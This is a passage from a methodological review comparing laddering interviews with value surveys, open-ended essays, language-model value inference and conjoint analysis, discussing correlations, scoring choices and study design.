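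A yes-or-no score for whether someone mentioned a value also limits how strongly the interview can correlate with a survey. Suppose survey scores for security follow a bell curve, and the people who mention security in the interview are exactly the half who rate it highest. The correlation between the two scores would be only about .80. If the people who mention it are exactly the top tenth, it would be about .58. The correlation falls short of 1 because the yes-or-no score gives the same score to people who care a little about security and people who don't care at all. A researcher might wrongly take the low correlation as a sign that the two methods disagree.

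### Is the top of the ladder the top priority?

Another approach is to score values by how high they appear on the ladder. If everything lower down is only a means to the final answer, the final answer seems to matter most. This assumes that the links run in one direction.

In *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (2007), van Rekom and Wierenga found that means-end relationships often run in both directions. People who said that A was a means to B were also likely to say that B was a means to A. An ordinary laddering interview can easily miss this, because the interviewer asks "Why is that important to you?", which covers only one direction.

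Their working paper, *Means-End Relations* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2002), describes how they tested it. They held laddering interviews with 20 Dutch students about choosing an employer, and picked the 11 goals that the students most often gave as reasons for something else. These included feeling fine, being motivated and getting far in one's career. They then sent out a questionnaire with questions about every pair of goals in both directions, and 136 students completed this part.

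The odds of a student accepting a link were on average about 3.3 times as high if the student had accepted the reverse link. If the goals formed a strict hierarchy, a student who accepted one direction would reject the other. Students varied a lot, with 70 leaning towards two-way links and 45 leaning the other way. Across the 55 pairs of goals, the share of students who accepted a link in one direction correlated at .28 with the share who accepted the reverse. Three versions of a similar questionnaire at a Dutch software company gave correlations of .26, .37 and .43.

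The students accepted about three-quarters of all possible links, so some two-way links would have arisen by chance. To allow for this, van Rekom and Wierenga compared each student's answers with 10,000 random sets that had the same totals for each goal. The students as a group still had more two-way links than expected by chance.

Two-way links can make sense, since doing a job well can make someone feel good and feeling good can help them do it well. The finding doesn't extend to every step of a ladder, because a chip's strong flavour might help someone's self-esteem, but self-esteem doesn't make the chip taste stronger. But the 11 goals all came from higher up the ladder, where a researcher would have to decide what counts as the top.

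Pieters and colleagues had concluded that their students' reasons for losing weight were strongly hierarchical, because most links ran from concrete goals to abstract ones. But they measured a goal's abstractness by how often it came second in a link in the same data, which favours that result. They also deleted the last answer whenever a student went from one goal to another and straight back. Van Rekom and Wierenga point out that the remaining data still contain a loop between self-esteem, confidence and achievement.

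The employer study also included a direct test of whether height reflects importance. Students rated how important each goal was to them, and van Rekom and Wierenga correlated the average ratings with three possible scores for the ten goals that appeared on the map:

| Score | Where it came from | Correlation with rated importance |
|---|---|---|
| Level on the map | 20 interviews | −.09 |
| Number of links leading into the goal | 20 interviews | .60 |
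| Centrality (links in and out) | Questionnaire | .74 |

Getting far in one's career was on the second-highest level of the map but had the lowest rating. Satisfaction was on the lowest of the four levels these goals occupied and had almost the highest rating.

Van Rekom and Wierenga therefore recommend looking at centrality instead of height. The evidence against height is stronger than the evidence for centrality. With only ten goals, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of .74 runs from about .2 to .9, and the interval for the correlation of .60 includes zero. The centrality scores also came from the same questionnaire as the importance ratings, whereas a researcher with only laddering interviews would have to calculate centrality from the links in them. All three correlations concern group averages, not individual students.

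Centrality can also understate the importance of terminal values, because the last answer in a three-step ladder has only a link in, while the middle answer has one link in and one link out. In Pieters and colleagues' data, for example, physical appearance was involved in 26% of all links and happiness in only 9%, although the students usually gave physical appearance as a reason for wanting something else and happiness as an end. Self-esteem had the highest centrality, at 30%.

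Counting only the links that lead into a value avoids this penalty. Reynolds and Gutman used this count when they suggested that belonging might be the core value for wine coolers, with 20 direct links and 56 indirect ones, which pass through other answers. But including indirect links favors values at the end of longer ladders, since the last answer in a five-step ladder gets three indirect links and the last answer in a two-step ladder gets none. Direct links alone give nearly the same score as a count of mentions, so counting mentions is reasonable if the researcher adjusts for how much each person said.

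### What a missing answer means

All of these scores are zero for a value the person never mentions. A zero may mean the person didn't consider the value at all in the interview, whereas a very low survey score means the person considered it and found it unimportant.

Kilwinger and van Dam illustrate the problem with two imaginary groups of farmers. One group says that using less pesticide saves money and is better for their health, while the other mentions only money. The second group may care less about health, or they may care just as much but not know that pesticides can harm it. They may also be organic farmers who don't consider the amount of pesticide when they make this choice. A low interview score for health should go with a low survey score only in the first case. People may also leave out a value they hold because it doesn't come to mind.

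In the organic-food study, 22 of the 30 Thai interviewees lived with their families, but responsibility for family came up only 11 times, so at least 19 people never mentioned it. They probably still feel responsible for their families, but may not connect that responsibility with organic food.

A researcher can find out more by asking follow-up questions after the laddering, so that the questions don't influence the ladders. She could ask the farmers whether pesticides affect their health and how much their health matters to them. A farmer who says that pesticides don't affect his health, but that his health matters a lot to him, should count as valuing health, even though it appears on none of his ladders.

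## Laddering compared with value surveys

No published study appears to have given the same people both a laddering interview and a standard value survey (the RVS, LOV, SVS or PVQ) and reported how closely each person's results matched. The available evidence comes from studies that compared laddering with other kinds of questionnaire or compared whole groups.

Cost probably explains some of the gap. Kilwinger and van Dam note that open-ended laddering is the recommended form for samples of under 50 people. If 50 people did both tasks and their scores correlated at .4, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .14 to .61. The true correlation could be close to zero, or nearly as high as that between two very similar surveys. Narrowing the interval to about .1 on either side would take about 270 people and 300 hours of interviews. Language models can now conduct laddering interviews,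 which may make a study of this size affordable.

### Ladders and ticked links

*An investigation into the association pattern technique* (ter Hofstede, Audenaert and colleagues, 1998) kept the subject, beef, the same and changed little besides how people answered. It compared laddering with the association pattern technique, a tick-box questionnaire with one grid for links between attributes and consequences and another for links between consequences and values. The results of the two methods differed in content, but the researchers couldn't reject the hypothesis that their structure was the same.

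Content here means how often each attribute, consequence or value comes up, and structure means which ones go together. An invented example with two consequences and two values shows how content can differ while structure stays the same. The numbers are counts of links.

| Method and consequence | Leads to enjoyment | Leads to self-respect |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews: tastes good | 12 | 4 |
| Interviews: don't get fat | 3 | 6 |
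| Questionnaire: tastes good | 80 | 40 |
| Questionnaire: don't get fat | 40 | 120 |

Enjoyment accounts for 60% of the links in the interviews but 43% in the questionnaire, so the content differs. To compare the structure, we can use the odds that a consequence leads to enjoyment rather than self-respect. In the interviews, these odds are 3 to 1 for good taste and 1 to 2 for not getting fat, so they are six times as high for taste. In the questionnaire, they are 2 to 1 and 1 to 3, so they are again six times as high for taste.

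A loglinear test makes this comparison for a whole table at once. The analyst builds a model that predicts the logarithm of each count from the method, the consequence, the value and their combinations. The analyst then constrains the model so that the connection between consequences and values is equally strong in both methods. If the counts differ from the constrained model's predictions by more than chance would explain, the analyst rejects the hypothesis of equal structure.

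If they don't, the structures may be the same, or there may be too few ladders to tell. In the example, the odds ratio of 6 for the interviews is based on only 25 links, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 (no connection) to 36. To show that two structures are the same, an analyst has to decide beforehand how big a difference would matter, and then collect enough data to rule out one that big.

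Some of the similarity could also come from the design of the two methods. The grids have no place for links that run from values back to consequences, and ordinary laddering tends to miss those too.

The two grids also record less than a full ladder does. Suppose a woman eats less of one kind of chip because it tastes strong, which helps her figure, and less of another because the bag is small, which saves her money. She would tick "eat less" for both attributes, and then both "better figure" and "save money" as results of eating less. Nobody could tell from her ticks which attribute led to which result.

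Still, the content differed even though people in this comparison were talking about beef under both methods. A survey about life in general differs from the interviews in subject as well as format, so we should expect its content to differ at least as much.

*Two means to the same end* (2000), a study of pleasure travel, came a little closer to an ordinary value survey. The researchers drew one map of travellers' values from ticked links and another from importance ratings. The second map joined two things if their ratings were correlated, meaning that people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. The ticked links gave a denser and more consistent map.

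Correlations between ratings are a poor substitute for asking people how they link product features to values. If older travellers care more about both quiet hotels and security, the two ratings will correlate even if nobody thinks a quiet hotel makes them more secure. And if every traveller thinks a good beach helps them relax, and gives both the top rating, the ratings don't vary and so can't correlate. A researcher who added product features to the LOV and had people rate everything would therefore still not learn the reasons people would have given in a laddering interview.

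### Links and rated importance in one company

The most detailed comparison of laddering with importance ratings comes from a study at an information technology company with 900 employees. In *Sensemaking from Actions*, Van Rekom, van Riel and Wierenga (2000) wanted to know what drives employees in their daily work. They distrusted general statements of belief, since an airline clerk who praises customer-friendliness may not spend an hour finding a seat for an angry customer. So they began each interview with something the employee had done. The interviewer could ask what the employee was doing at ten o'clock the previous morning and why they did it that way, then move on to the usual laddering questions.

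The researchers interviewed 25 randomly chosen employees and found 54 actions and goals that at least six people mentioned. To shorten the list, they projected a map of the results with the most general goals at the top, then gradually uncovered it downwards until the company's top managers said they could recognise their own organisation. By then 24 goals were visible, including delivering quality, making a profit, being creative and enjoying one's work.

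Next, they sent a questionnaire to every fourth employee and got 146 back. Each person looked at eight of the goals and marked whether each one was important for achieving each of the other 23. For example, 96% agreed that bringing in orders was important for making a profit. Nine months later, 143 employees rated the importance of 23 of the goals on a seven-point scale in a separate survey.

Van Rekom and colleagues scored each goal by counting the links into and out of it. For the questionnaire, the score is the average number of links that people accepted, out of a possible 46. The table shows five of the goals.

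| Goal | Links in the interviews | Links in the questionnaire | Rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver quality | 25 | 29.7 | 6.66 |
| Bring in orders | 25 | 25.5 | 5.41 |
| Focus on a market | 13 | 15.0 | 4.10 |
| Offer surplus value | 4 | 26.3 | 6.08 |
| Be professional | 3 | 30.9 | 6.35 |

Across the 23 goals, the number of links a goal had in the questionnaire correlated .91 with its rated importance (95% confidence interval about .80 to .96), but the number it had in the interviews correlated only .23 (−.20 to .59). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A goal's height on the interview map correlated .31 with its rated importance, only slightly higher than its number of links in the interviews.

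This result is worse for laddering than the one van Rekom and Wierenga found among Dutch students choosing an employer, a correlation of .60 between interview links and importance. They counted only links leading into a goal, which may be a better score, but they had only ten goals, so the two results could easily differ by chance.

The goals in the survey came from the interviews, so a mismatch between lists doesn't explain the low correlation. The correlation also compares group averages, which are usually easier to match than individuals' scores. Judging by the interview map alone, bringing in orders was one of the two most important goals in the company, but the employees who rated the goals put it 17th out of 23.

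One reason is that 25 interviews don't give a stable picture of the links. Van Rekom and colleagues split the interviewees at random into groups of 13 and 12 and checked whether the same results appeared in both. The coefficient of agreement, which is 1 if the two groups produce identical lists, was .82 for the actions and goals but at most .55 for the links between them. The .82 figure is probably a little too high, because the calculation included only actions and goals that at least six of the 25 people had mentioned. This left out any that came up three times in one group and hardly at all in the other.

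If the links in the beef study's interviews were similarly unstable, the loglinear test would have had little chance of detecting a difference in structure, whereas a difference in content would have been easier to see.

It is less clear that instability explains the whole gap at the company. The number of links a goal had in the interviews correlated only .26 with its number in the questionnaire. If both methods measured the same thing and the questionnaire had no error, a correlation this low would mean the interview counts had a reliability of about .07, making them almost pure noise. But with 24 goals the true correlation could be as high as .60, which would require a reliability of only .36. Another likely reason for the gap, according to Van Rekom and colleagues, is that a laddering interviewer follows one chain upwards and misses the sideways connections that the questionnaire covers.

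The company may also have changed between the interviews and the ratings survey. After seeing the interview results, the managers decided that bringing in orders had become far too prominent and immediately revised the reward structure to put more weight on profitability and client satisfaction. If they did so before the survey, the low rating for orders could partly reflect the new rewards, and the interview results might have been accurate at the time. But this can't account for most of the disagreement, because leaving out orders raises the correlation between interview links and importance only to about .31.

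The correlation of .91 also needs care, because the wording of the questions may have inflated it. Both figures come from questionnaires, and the questionnaire about links used the word "important" in every question, as in "keeping each other informed is important in order to motivate people". Someone who considers keeping each other informed unimportant might mark most statements that begin this way wrong without thinking much about each link. That would raise the correlation for links leading out of a goal, because "important" describes the means, not the end.

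We can check this because van Rekom and colleagues published the full table of links. The number of links leading out of a goal correlates about .60 with its rated importance, and the number leading into it correlates about .80. So the question's wording may have contributed, but the correlation is stronger for links leading into a goal, where the question didn't describe that goal as important.

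In a later article on the same two-step method, *A Methodology for Assessing Organizational Core Values* (van Rekom, van Riel and Wierenga, 2006), the same researchers report that the most central values in the questionnaire were the most important to employees and the most stable over time. They compare the method with traditional value surveys and say they want to find the values people show in their daily behaviour rather than "espoused 'truisms'".

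The agreement with importance ratings does little to support that claim, because traditional value surveys collect the same kind of ratings. If these ratings mostly record truisms, a method that closely reproduces them has the same problem. If they are accurate, the company could have obtained nearly the same ranking by asking one question per goal instead of hundreds about links. Either way, the interviews were useful for finding out which goals to ask about, since "bring in orders" and "be asked for by clients" are not on any standard list of values.

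The stability result is stronger independent evidence, because what people merely feel they ought to say might change with fashion. But truisms can be stable too, and when nearly everyone rates a value near the top of a scale, its rating has little room to change.

### Detail and agreement in two studies of managers

The IT company's results describe its workforce as a whole. Two studies from 2002 looked more closely at what managers and personnel staff said in interviews, but neither reports a correlation between laddering and a standard survey.

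In *Eliciting information about the values of HRM practitioners using laddering interviews*, Foote and Lamb (2002) wanted to understand how values influence the way personnel practitioners behave at work. They used a questionnaire and then a laddering interview with practitioners who were studying for a British professional qualification. The interviews produced more detailed information and more specific goals than the questionnaire did.

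A laddering interview can give more detail than a survey whether or not the two agree. Suppose a practitioner ticks "fairness" on a questionnaire and says in the interview that part-time staff should get the same training as everyone else. The interview adds detail, but the two answers agree. If she ticks "fairness" and all her ladders end at protecting the company from lawsuits, the interview is just as detailed, but the answers conflict. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to report how often each occurred.

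The order of the tasks also matters here. Someone who has just answered questions about ethics may have ethical goals in mind when an interviewer asks why something is important. Having half the participants do the interview first would show how much the order affects their answers.

Bourne (2002), in *An Exploration into the Relationship Between Managers' Personal Values and Their Interpretation*, compared laddering with career stories, which don't depend on "why" questions. He interviewed senior managers at three companies, identified their personal values with an adapted form of laddering, and also inferred values from how they told their career stories. These stories are a useful addition because they cover decisions made over many years. For example, if a manager's ladders end at security but the manager has left three safe jobs to start something new, the researcher has a reason to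 ask more questions.

Bourne combined the two sources to build a picture of each manager, which makes sense for understanding individuals but is a weak test of whether the sources agree. A stricter test would need separate coders for the ladders and the stories, each blind to the other's results.

Bourne's main finding, which bears more clearly on surveys, was that managers generally felt they shared their company's official values but disagreed about which values those were and what the words meant. At one company, managers' interpretations of phrases such as "freedom through responsibility" and "strength through diversity" tended to differ in line with their own priorities, which suggests that people adapt the company's words to what they already care about.

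Company slogans are vaguer than most survey items, but Kamakura and Novak suspected that people also interpret "warm relationships" on the LOV differently. Two people who mean different things by a value could give it the same score on the survey but have quite different ladders. If a researcher then found a low correlation between survey scores and ladders, these differences in interpretation would be part of the reason, and scoring the interviews more reliably wouldn't fix that.

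### Do ladders and surveys answer different questions?

The idea that surveys and laddering serve different purposes goes back at least to the early years of laddering in market research. Reynolds (1985), in *Implications for value research*, contrasts "macro" approaches to consumer values with "micro" ones. The macro example is VALS, a commercial system that sorts consumers into types by their values and lifestyles. The micro example is the means-end model, the theory behind laddering. Reynolds proposes studying how much that model adds to our understanding of how similar people think products are and which ones they prefer.

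On this view, the test of a ladder is whether it helps explain a judgment about products. It needn't match a person's general priorities.

In an early airline study that van Rekom and Wierenga cite, a passenger's ladder led from the type of aircraft to more space, physical comfort, getting more done, accomplishment and finally self-esteem. The chip buyer's ladder also ended at self-esteem, but it went from a strong flavour to eating less and having a better figure. A value survey could show that self-esteem matters equally to both people, but not that one wants legroom and the other wants a strong flavour.

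*Means-end chain theory applied to Irish convenience food consumers* (2005) found something similar within one type of product. Two groups of consumers, "hedonistic" and "adventurous", connected prepared food with the same values. Both thought it helped them feel good about themselves, relax and keep their families happy, but was bad for the family's health, wellbeing and security. However, the hedonistic group liked having a treat and worried about weight, while the adventurous group liked variety and doubted the quality of the ingredients.

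These consumers' feelings about their families gave them reasons both to buy prepared food and to avoid it. Someone who cares a lot about family might buy more because it makes for a happier evening, or less because she thinks it is unhealthy. Her survey score for family wouldn't predict which, but her ladders might.

At the IT company, the goals with the most links were also the ones that people rated as most important, with a correlation of .91. The links and the ratings both concerned work at the company and used the same list. This result counts against a stronger version of the argument, that importance and links are entirely separate. Asking about links instead of importance doesn't by itself produce a different ranking for a group.

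That result suggests that something else makes laddering disagree with a general value survey. It could be the interview's focus on one product, its lack of a fixed list, or the small number of answers per person. None of the studies above varied these factors one at a time with the same people.

Interviewing people about several products would help show how much the focus on one product matters. If ladders about chips, airlines and banks all reflect a person's general values as well as the particular product, their average should be closer to that person's survey scores than any single ladder is. Suppose that security scores from interviews about one product correlate .2 with security scores from a survey, and .1 with security scores from interviews about any other product. Averaging ten products would then raise the correlation with the survey to about .46. If the correlation stayed near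 .2, the scores from different products would have to share something that the survey doesn't measure, such as a habit of giving the same final answer to any long series of "why" questions.

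## Other open-ended answers compared with value surveys

Researchers have also compared value surveys with other open-ended answers, such as essays about one's values, social media posts and chats with a language model. As in laddering, people choose their own words, but the samples are often much larger because researchers don't have to interview each person for an hour.

Nobody follows up these answers by repeatedly asking "why", as a laddering interviewer would, so when someone writes that they value hard work, we don't learn whether they want the money, the sense of achievement or a secure family. Most of the texts also aren't about a product, so if they match surveys poorly, a focus on one product can't be the reason.

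### What fixed lists leave out

Rokeach wanted his 36 values to be reasonably comprehensive, but he wrote in 1973 that "no claim can yet be made" that they were (quoted in Schwartz, 1994). Braithwaite and Law (1985) gave the list qualified support. It was weakest on physical well-being and individual rights, and it also left out thriftiness and being carefree.

The gap in physical well-being matters for interviews about food because the organic-food buyers in Winterstein and colleagues' study often talked about well-being and a long life.

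Researchers can also test a survey's list of values against value words from a dictionary. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) describes an Estonian study in which experts found 560 value words in a dictionary and cut them to 78, which 294 people rated along with the SVS. Scales built from the Estonian words correlated only about .20 to .50 with the SVS scales. Both sets of scores were ratings, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the lists.

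### Essays about values

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, asked 767 people online to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. The same people also wrote about what they had done in the past week and filled in the SVS, with the tasks in random order.

A program then grouped words that tended to occur together in the essays, which produced 16 themes for the values essays, including religion, honesty, work and personal growth. A person's score for a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it. Half of the themes, including work and growth, had no correlation as strong as .1 with any of the ten SVS values. The others mostly had weak correlations with related values, such as honesty with benevolence.

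Boyd and colleagues conclude that the SVS misses much of what people say they value. Their example is "Participant Z", who wrote an essay about being moral, sociable, hard-working and positive. They see no particularly strong values in this person's SVS scores, but the essay's work score is 4.76%, compared with an average of 1.10%.

But the essay is only 84 words long, so 4.76% is four words. They appear to be "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", which is on the list of work words. One "best" comes from "hoping for the best", which has nothing to do with work. The SVS scores aren't flat either. Power is 1.72 points below the person's own average, and self-direction is 0.88 points above it.

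In the essay, Participant Z wants to work hard and earn money honestly in order to live "a healthy and normal life". That is already a short ladder, with work near the bottom, but a word count gives equal weight to the work and the life it is for. A laddering interviewer would ask why a normal life matters, and the answer might be a value that the SVS does cover, such as security.

Next, Boyd and colleagues tested which scores better predicted behaviour. They found 27 themes in the essays about the past week, including chores, gaming and pet care. Fourteen of these themes correlated at .1 or more with at least one score from the values essays, and only 6 did with at least one score from the SVS.

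Chance explains little of this difference. The essays had more opportunities to match, since there were 16 essay themes and ten SVS values. But with 767 people, chance would produce only about two matches for the essays and one or two for the SVS.

A bigger problem is that the measure of behaviour is also an essay by the same person. Some words count towards both a value and a behaviour. "Child" belongs to the family theme in the values essays and to the family-care theme in the other essays, and "money" and "spend" also appear in both sets of themes. A parent of small children is likely to mention them in both essays, while someone without children may value family just as much but have no childcare to report. A match between the parent's two essays would then reflect their circumstances more than their priorities.

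Boyd and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Facebook updates of 130,828 people, with shared words removed. The essay-derived value themes again had many more links with behaviour than the SVS did. However, the value and behaviour scores this time came from the same updates, so a single post about praying in church could raise a person's score for religion as both a value and a behaviour.

In a related criticism, Ponizovskiy and colleagues, who include Boyd, argue that themes derived from a set of texts unsurprisingly explain those texts better than a general theory does, but are hard to apply elsewhere. So the result is only weak evidence that people's own words predict what they do better than a survey. It does suggest that open answers contain details of daily life that a survey misses. Ladders probably contain them too, since they start from something a person buys or does.

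### Counting words for Schwartz's values

To compare the same value in text and in a survey, Ponizovskiy and colleagues built a dictionary of 1,068 words, each assigned to one of Schwartz's ten values. Both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, because the dictionary measures how often people refer to a value, whether or not they approve of it. They applied it to Boyd's essays, combining each person's two essays, and to the updates of over 1,300 Facebook users who had taken the SVS. The table shows how strongly each value's word score correlated with its SVS score across people.

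| Value | Essays | Facebook updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | .31 | .16 |
| Universalism | .29 | .14 |
| Self-direction | .23 | .11 |
| Hedonism | .22 | .10 |
| Benevolence | .18 | .07 |
| Achievement | .17 | .10 |
| Stimulation | .12 | .11 |
| Conformity | .07 | −.05 |
| Security | .00 | .02 |
| Power | −.02 | −.04 |

The correlations average about .16 for the essays and .07 for the Facebook updates, far below the .65 to .79 between Bouman and colleagues' two surveys. The essays probably matched the surveys better than the updates did because half of each person's essay text was about their values.

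People who used more power words in their essays didn't value power more, but they scored higher on self-direction (.19) and universalism (.15). This is probably because people who complain about bossy people or unequal societies use the vocabulary of power without wanting any. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest instead that wanting power is socially undesirable, so those who mention it tend to be independent-minded. A laddering interviewer can usually tell whether someone is complaining about power or wants it, so the first problem shouldn't arise in laddering. But people could be even more reluctant to admit wanting power face to face.

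Unreliable word scores also lower these correlations, but it is hard to tell by how much. Within the essays, the words for each value were highly consistent with one another (average reliability .96). But when Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared what 1,235 bloggers wrote in 2003 and 2004, the scores for the relative importance of each value correlated at only .32 on average, from .16 for power to .63 for tradition. If SVS scales have a reliability of about .7, correcting for unreliability raises the average essay correlation from .16 to .19 using the .96 figure, or to about .33 using the .32 figure. Even .33 is far below what we would expect if the essays and the survey measured the same thing.

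The same study also compared the order of all ten values within each person. The order in a person's essays correlated .41 on average with the order in their SVS answers. After removing the similarity due to priorities that people share, the correlation fell to .20. For Facebook, it fell from .33 to .10.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which someone close to each person described that person's values. Those profiles correlated .80 with the person's own, and .66 after the same adjustment. The correlations are presumably higher partly because both profiles used the same list of values and the same kind of scale. The people describing someone else may also just have repeated what that person says about themselves. Still, the agreement makes it harder to argue, as Boyd and colleagues do, that questionnaires are inadequate because they don't match people's essays.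 If a survey profile were mostly an arbitrary response to a form, someone else shouldn't be able to reproduce it so well.

Researchers can get higher correlations by using a statistical model to weight many categories of words. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014) compared the word use of 799 Reddit users with their survey answers. According to Ponizovskiy and colleagues' summary, no single category correlated above .18 with a PVQ score, but together the categories explained 13.8% to 18.2% of the variation in scores, equivalent to correlations of about .37 to .43. These numbers may be too high. In a sample of 799, even 60 categories unrelated to values would explain about 7.5% of the variation if researchers fitted and tested the model on the same people. Such a model can also predict a value from words that reflect age or hobbies associated with it, even if the person never expressed the value.

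Word counts are also a crude way to score open answers, so an average correlation of .16 isn't a good forecast for laddering. Coders who read a whole ladder wouldn't take "hoping for the best" as a sign of ambition. But ladders about chips have a narrower subject than these essays, which could lower the correlation.

### Language models that infer values from chats

Language models can take context into account, which avoids some of the problems with word counts. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well a language model could infer people's values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend and had no instructions to ask about values. They sent it an average of 159 messages each. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to the 57-item PVQ, which measures Schwartz's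 19 narrower values. The researchers compared these predictions with the person's own answers.

The predictions matched exactly 30% of the time and were within one point, on the six-point scale, 64% of the time. These percentages make the predictions look better than they were, because people's answers tend to cluster. For self-direction of thought, 75% of the predictions were within one point, but the weighted kappa was only .01. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and penalises large errors more than small ones. If nearly everyone says they like forming their own ideas, a model can predict a 5 for everybody and almost always be close without distinguishing between individuals.

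Across the 19 values, kappa averaged .25 and ranged from .01 to .48 (for humility). These are the closest figures in the study to a correlation across people, although they appear to cover single answers, which are noisier than scale scores. Yun and colleagues also report a correlation of about .58, but it is for aggregated values, so it could be high because the model and the participants both put, say, benevolence above power. With only 20 people, a correlation of .25 would also have a wide 95% confidence interval, from about −.22 to .62.

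We can learn little about the model from some of the low kappas. People's own three answers about self-direction of thought were barely consistent with one another (alpha .18), so no method could have predicted them well. But kappa was only .08 for the security of society, even though people's answers and the model's were both fairly consistent (.71 and .79).

One participant's answers suggest why. He rated himself 5 out of 6 on wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the model predicted 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. A value can be missing from a ladder for the same reason. A better model couldn't have solved this problem from the same chats, but an interviewer could have asked him about the subject.

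After reading the model's explanation, the man started to agree that he didn't really think about the subject. Yun and colleagues worry that a fluent explanation can lead people to give up values they hold. An interviewer who suggests a reason to someone who is stuck could have a similar effect.

The model also based strong predictions on small details. It predicted that one participant, who had rated being wealthy 5 out of 6, cared little about wealth, partly because they had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. A single "why" might have shown whether they were saving money, liked the taste or just happened to be nearby.

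The survey wasn't always right either. In a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 75% of participants preferred the one based on their survey answers, and 25% preferred the model's. One of them realised they had misread some of the survey questions. A disagreement between open answers and a survey therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the open answers are wrong.

Yun and colleagues also had a language model answer questions such as "What are your thoughts on wealth?" as if it were the participant. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 0% to 100%, without knowing how the model had produced it. Answers based on the chats averaged 77%, answers based only on the 19 survey scores averaged 73%, and answers based on random values averaged 51%. So participants found the chat-based and survey-based answers about equally like them, even though the chats and the survey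 often gave different results for particular values. The ratings partly reflect style, which gave the chat-based answers an advantage.

### Agreement with readers or with the writer

Many studies check a language model's judgments against those of other people who read the same text, not against the writer's questionnaire answers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes inferring values from text as a separate and harder task than measuring them through self-report. Readers also often disagree. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people judged which of 19 values social media posts expressed, and two readers' judgments of the same post correlated at only about .20 on average. For 8 of the values, including achievement and personal security, readers who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post.

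Agreement is higher when texts are clearer and readers have fewer options. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and chose its main value from Schwartz's ten. They agreed 62% of the time, but these texts were probably easier than most, since two language models had already agreed on the main value of each.

Averaging several readers' ratings makes them more reliable. If any two readers correlate at .20, the average of four has a reliability of about .5, and the average of ten about .7. A language model can do as well as a typical reader or better. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a model's ratings of 4,503 posts had a typical error of 1.45 points relative to the readers' consensus, compared with 1.74 for a single reader's.

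This is useful evidence about coding, but the consensus can be wrong about the writer. If ten readers all took the cheap kebab as a sign of indifference to wealth, a model that agreed with them would get a perfect score even if the writer wanted to be rich. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the readers share. A team of coders who all value achievement may see too much of it in everyone's ladders, and their high agreement would hide the problem.

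Kostina and colleagues (2026) used 12 two-hour, open-ended interviews with residents in China, a format closer to laddering. They had language models identify the main Schwartz values people expressed and compared the results with expert analysts' readings. This tests whether a model can replace a human coder, but not whether the interviews agree with a survey.

Rescoring Boyd's essays could help explain their low correlations with the SVS. A language model could read the same 767 essays and rate each of Schwartz's values without seeing the survey answers. If the average correlation rose from .16 to, say, .40, crude scoring would explain much of the original mismatch, and well-coded ladders might also correlate more strongly with the survey. If it barely changed, the essays would contain little of what the survey measures.

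A new study could test whether asking "why" changes the correlation between people's open-ended answers and their SVS scores. Everyone would write an essay and take the SVS, and a random half would also answer "Why is that important to you?" several times about each value they named. With about 380 people in each half, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of .2 between the two groups' correlations. Repeating the question might bring people's answers closer to the general values in the survey. It might also lead people to respectable final answers that nearly everyone gives, which could lower the correlation.

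## Laddering and other direct questions compared with conjoint analysis

A conjoint task produces weights for attributes, such as a strong flavour or a low price, while a laddering interview ends in values. To compare the two, a researcher can look only at the attributes in each ladder, or try to carry the conjoint weights up each ladder to give the values weights too.

In the chips example, the flavour had a part-worth of 2 and the lower price a part-worth of 1. If a woman's ladders lead from flavour to self-esteem and from the low price to responsibility for her family, the analyst can assign 2 to self-esteem and 1 to family responsibility. But if flavour leads to both self-esteem and enjoyment, the analyst has to divide the 2 between them, and the ladders don't show in what proportion.

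A part-worth also combines reasons for and against. The woman might give a strong flavour +3 because it helps her eat less and −1 because it makes her thirsty. The conjoint task would show only the total of +2. Her ladders could reveal both reasons, but not how much each one matters to her.

The values' weights would also change with the price range. If the bags cost $2 and $5, family responsibility would overtake self-esteem, even though including a more expensive bag in the study wouldn't make anyone more devoted to their family.

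Most of the evidence therefore concerns attributes, and most of it compares conjoint analysis with direct questions that are simpler than laddering.

### Do the methods give attributes the same weight?

*The Validity of Alternative Measures of Attribute Importance*, by Martin and Winteregg, reviews studies that measured the importance of the same attributes in several ways. Heeler, Okechuku and Reid (1979) compared direct ratings of importance with conjoint analysis and with an information display board, where people uncover facts about products and the researcher records which facts they look at. Sheluga, Jaccard and Jacoby (1979) included graded paired comparisons, in which people judge which of two attributes matters more and by how much. Danes and colleagues (1980) asked students about spring break destinations. Their direct measure used conditional probabilities, such as how likely a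 student would be to pick a destination if it had a certain feature.

| Study | Methods compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heeler and colleagues | Direct ratings and conjoint | .59 |
| Heeler and colleagues | Direct ratings and display board | .53 |
| Heeler and colleagues | Conjoint and display board | .32 |
| Sheluga and colleagues | Direct ratings and conjoint | .38 |
| Sheluga and colleagues | Direct ratings and graded comparisons | .38 |
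| Sheluga and colleagues | Conjoint and graded comparisons | .67 |
| Danes and colleagues | Conditional probabilities and conjoint | About .95 |

None of the methods above lets people name the attributes themselves, as laddering does. Jaccard, Brinberg and Ackerman (1986), in *Assessing Attribute Importance*, used six methods. The closest to laddering was open elicitation, in which people list the attributes that matter most to them when they buy something. The others were direct ratings, conjoint analysis, the display board, paired comparisons and conditional probabilities.

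The six methods make 15 pairs, and the study compared each pair for both cars and birth control, giving 30 correlations. According to Martin and Winteregg, these ranged from .15 to .68, and only four were above .50. The highest were between direct ratings and conditional probabilities. Jaccard and colleagues concluded that the little agreement they found came from similarities between the methods. The review doesn't give a separate figure for open elicitation and conjoint analysis, but it was probably below .50 for both products.

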